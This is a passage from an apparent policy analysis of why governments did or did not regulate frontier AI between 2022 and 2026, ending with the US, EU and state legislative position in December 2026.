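| Experts doubted the danger | Visible capability brings action | The summit and the AI Act's new duties followed ChatGPT | GPT-3 brought almost none; Washington retreated in 2025 as expert forecasts grew shorter |
| Money | Action weakens as investment grows | SB 1047's veto; Anthropic's dropped pledge | State laws and EU powers took effect during record spending |
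| Governments answer only visible harm | Incidents matter more than arguments | The kill-switch bill; the ban on sexual deepfake tools | Bletchley, the AI Act's duties and SB 53 came before the incidents |
| Rivalry between states | Rules stall where the race is felt most | The United States has no federal law, while the EU has one | China regulated chatbots in 2023; Washington approved chip sales to China |
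| Worried people asked for little | Action follows once they ask | Bletchley came about seven months after the pause letter | No laboratory paused in 2023, and no government has banned superintelligence |

Every explanation was right about something, partly because several causes changed together. Between November 2022 and May 2023, the public gained access to a capable AI system, Microsoft promised OpenAI a reported $10 billion more, Hinton and Bengio spoke out about AI risk, and the AI safety field began asking for regulation. Any of these could have led to the Bletchley summit. Within two days in January 2025, a new US president took office, a strong Chinese competitor emerged, and a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI was announced.

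Researchers could see what GPT-3 could do in 2020, but governments hardly reacted until ChatGPT showed the public what such models could do. This helps separate the effect of limited evidence from the effect of limited public attention. If governments' reactions also depended on public attention in 2019, better evidence of progress would not have moved officials much while it stayed in technical papers and the AI Index.

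Public appeals also had limits. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. The institute's website lists 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter has.

Commercial interests and rivalry with China favored opposite American policies on chip exports. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had been delivered. The administration's willingness to allow these sales makes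 it hard to believe that fear of China was its overriding reason for light regulation.

### The position in December 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and AI was an election issue for the first time. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll combined the two subjects, so it does not show how many voters were thinking about extinction and how many about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

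No federal law yet binds the developers of the most advanced models. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, House Republicans hope to pass a bill that would give a federal centre for AI standards and testing $100 million a year. Democrats are rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which originally would have stopped states from adding their own audit and reporting duties. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Trump will still be president when the new Congress meets, so any bill will need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

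Restrictions on chip sales to China have better prospects. The leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. As in 2019, a rule aimed at China is easier to agree on than one for American laboratories.

The European Commission is still gathering information. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell and others have asked EU leaders to take stronger action if the answers are poor, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, since the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. In the United States, the next binding rules are in New York's RAISE Act, a state law that takes effect on 1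 January, two days before the new Congress meets.
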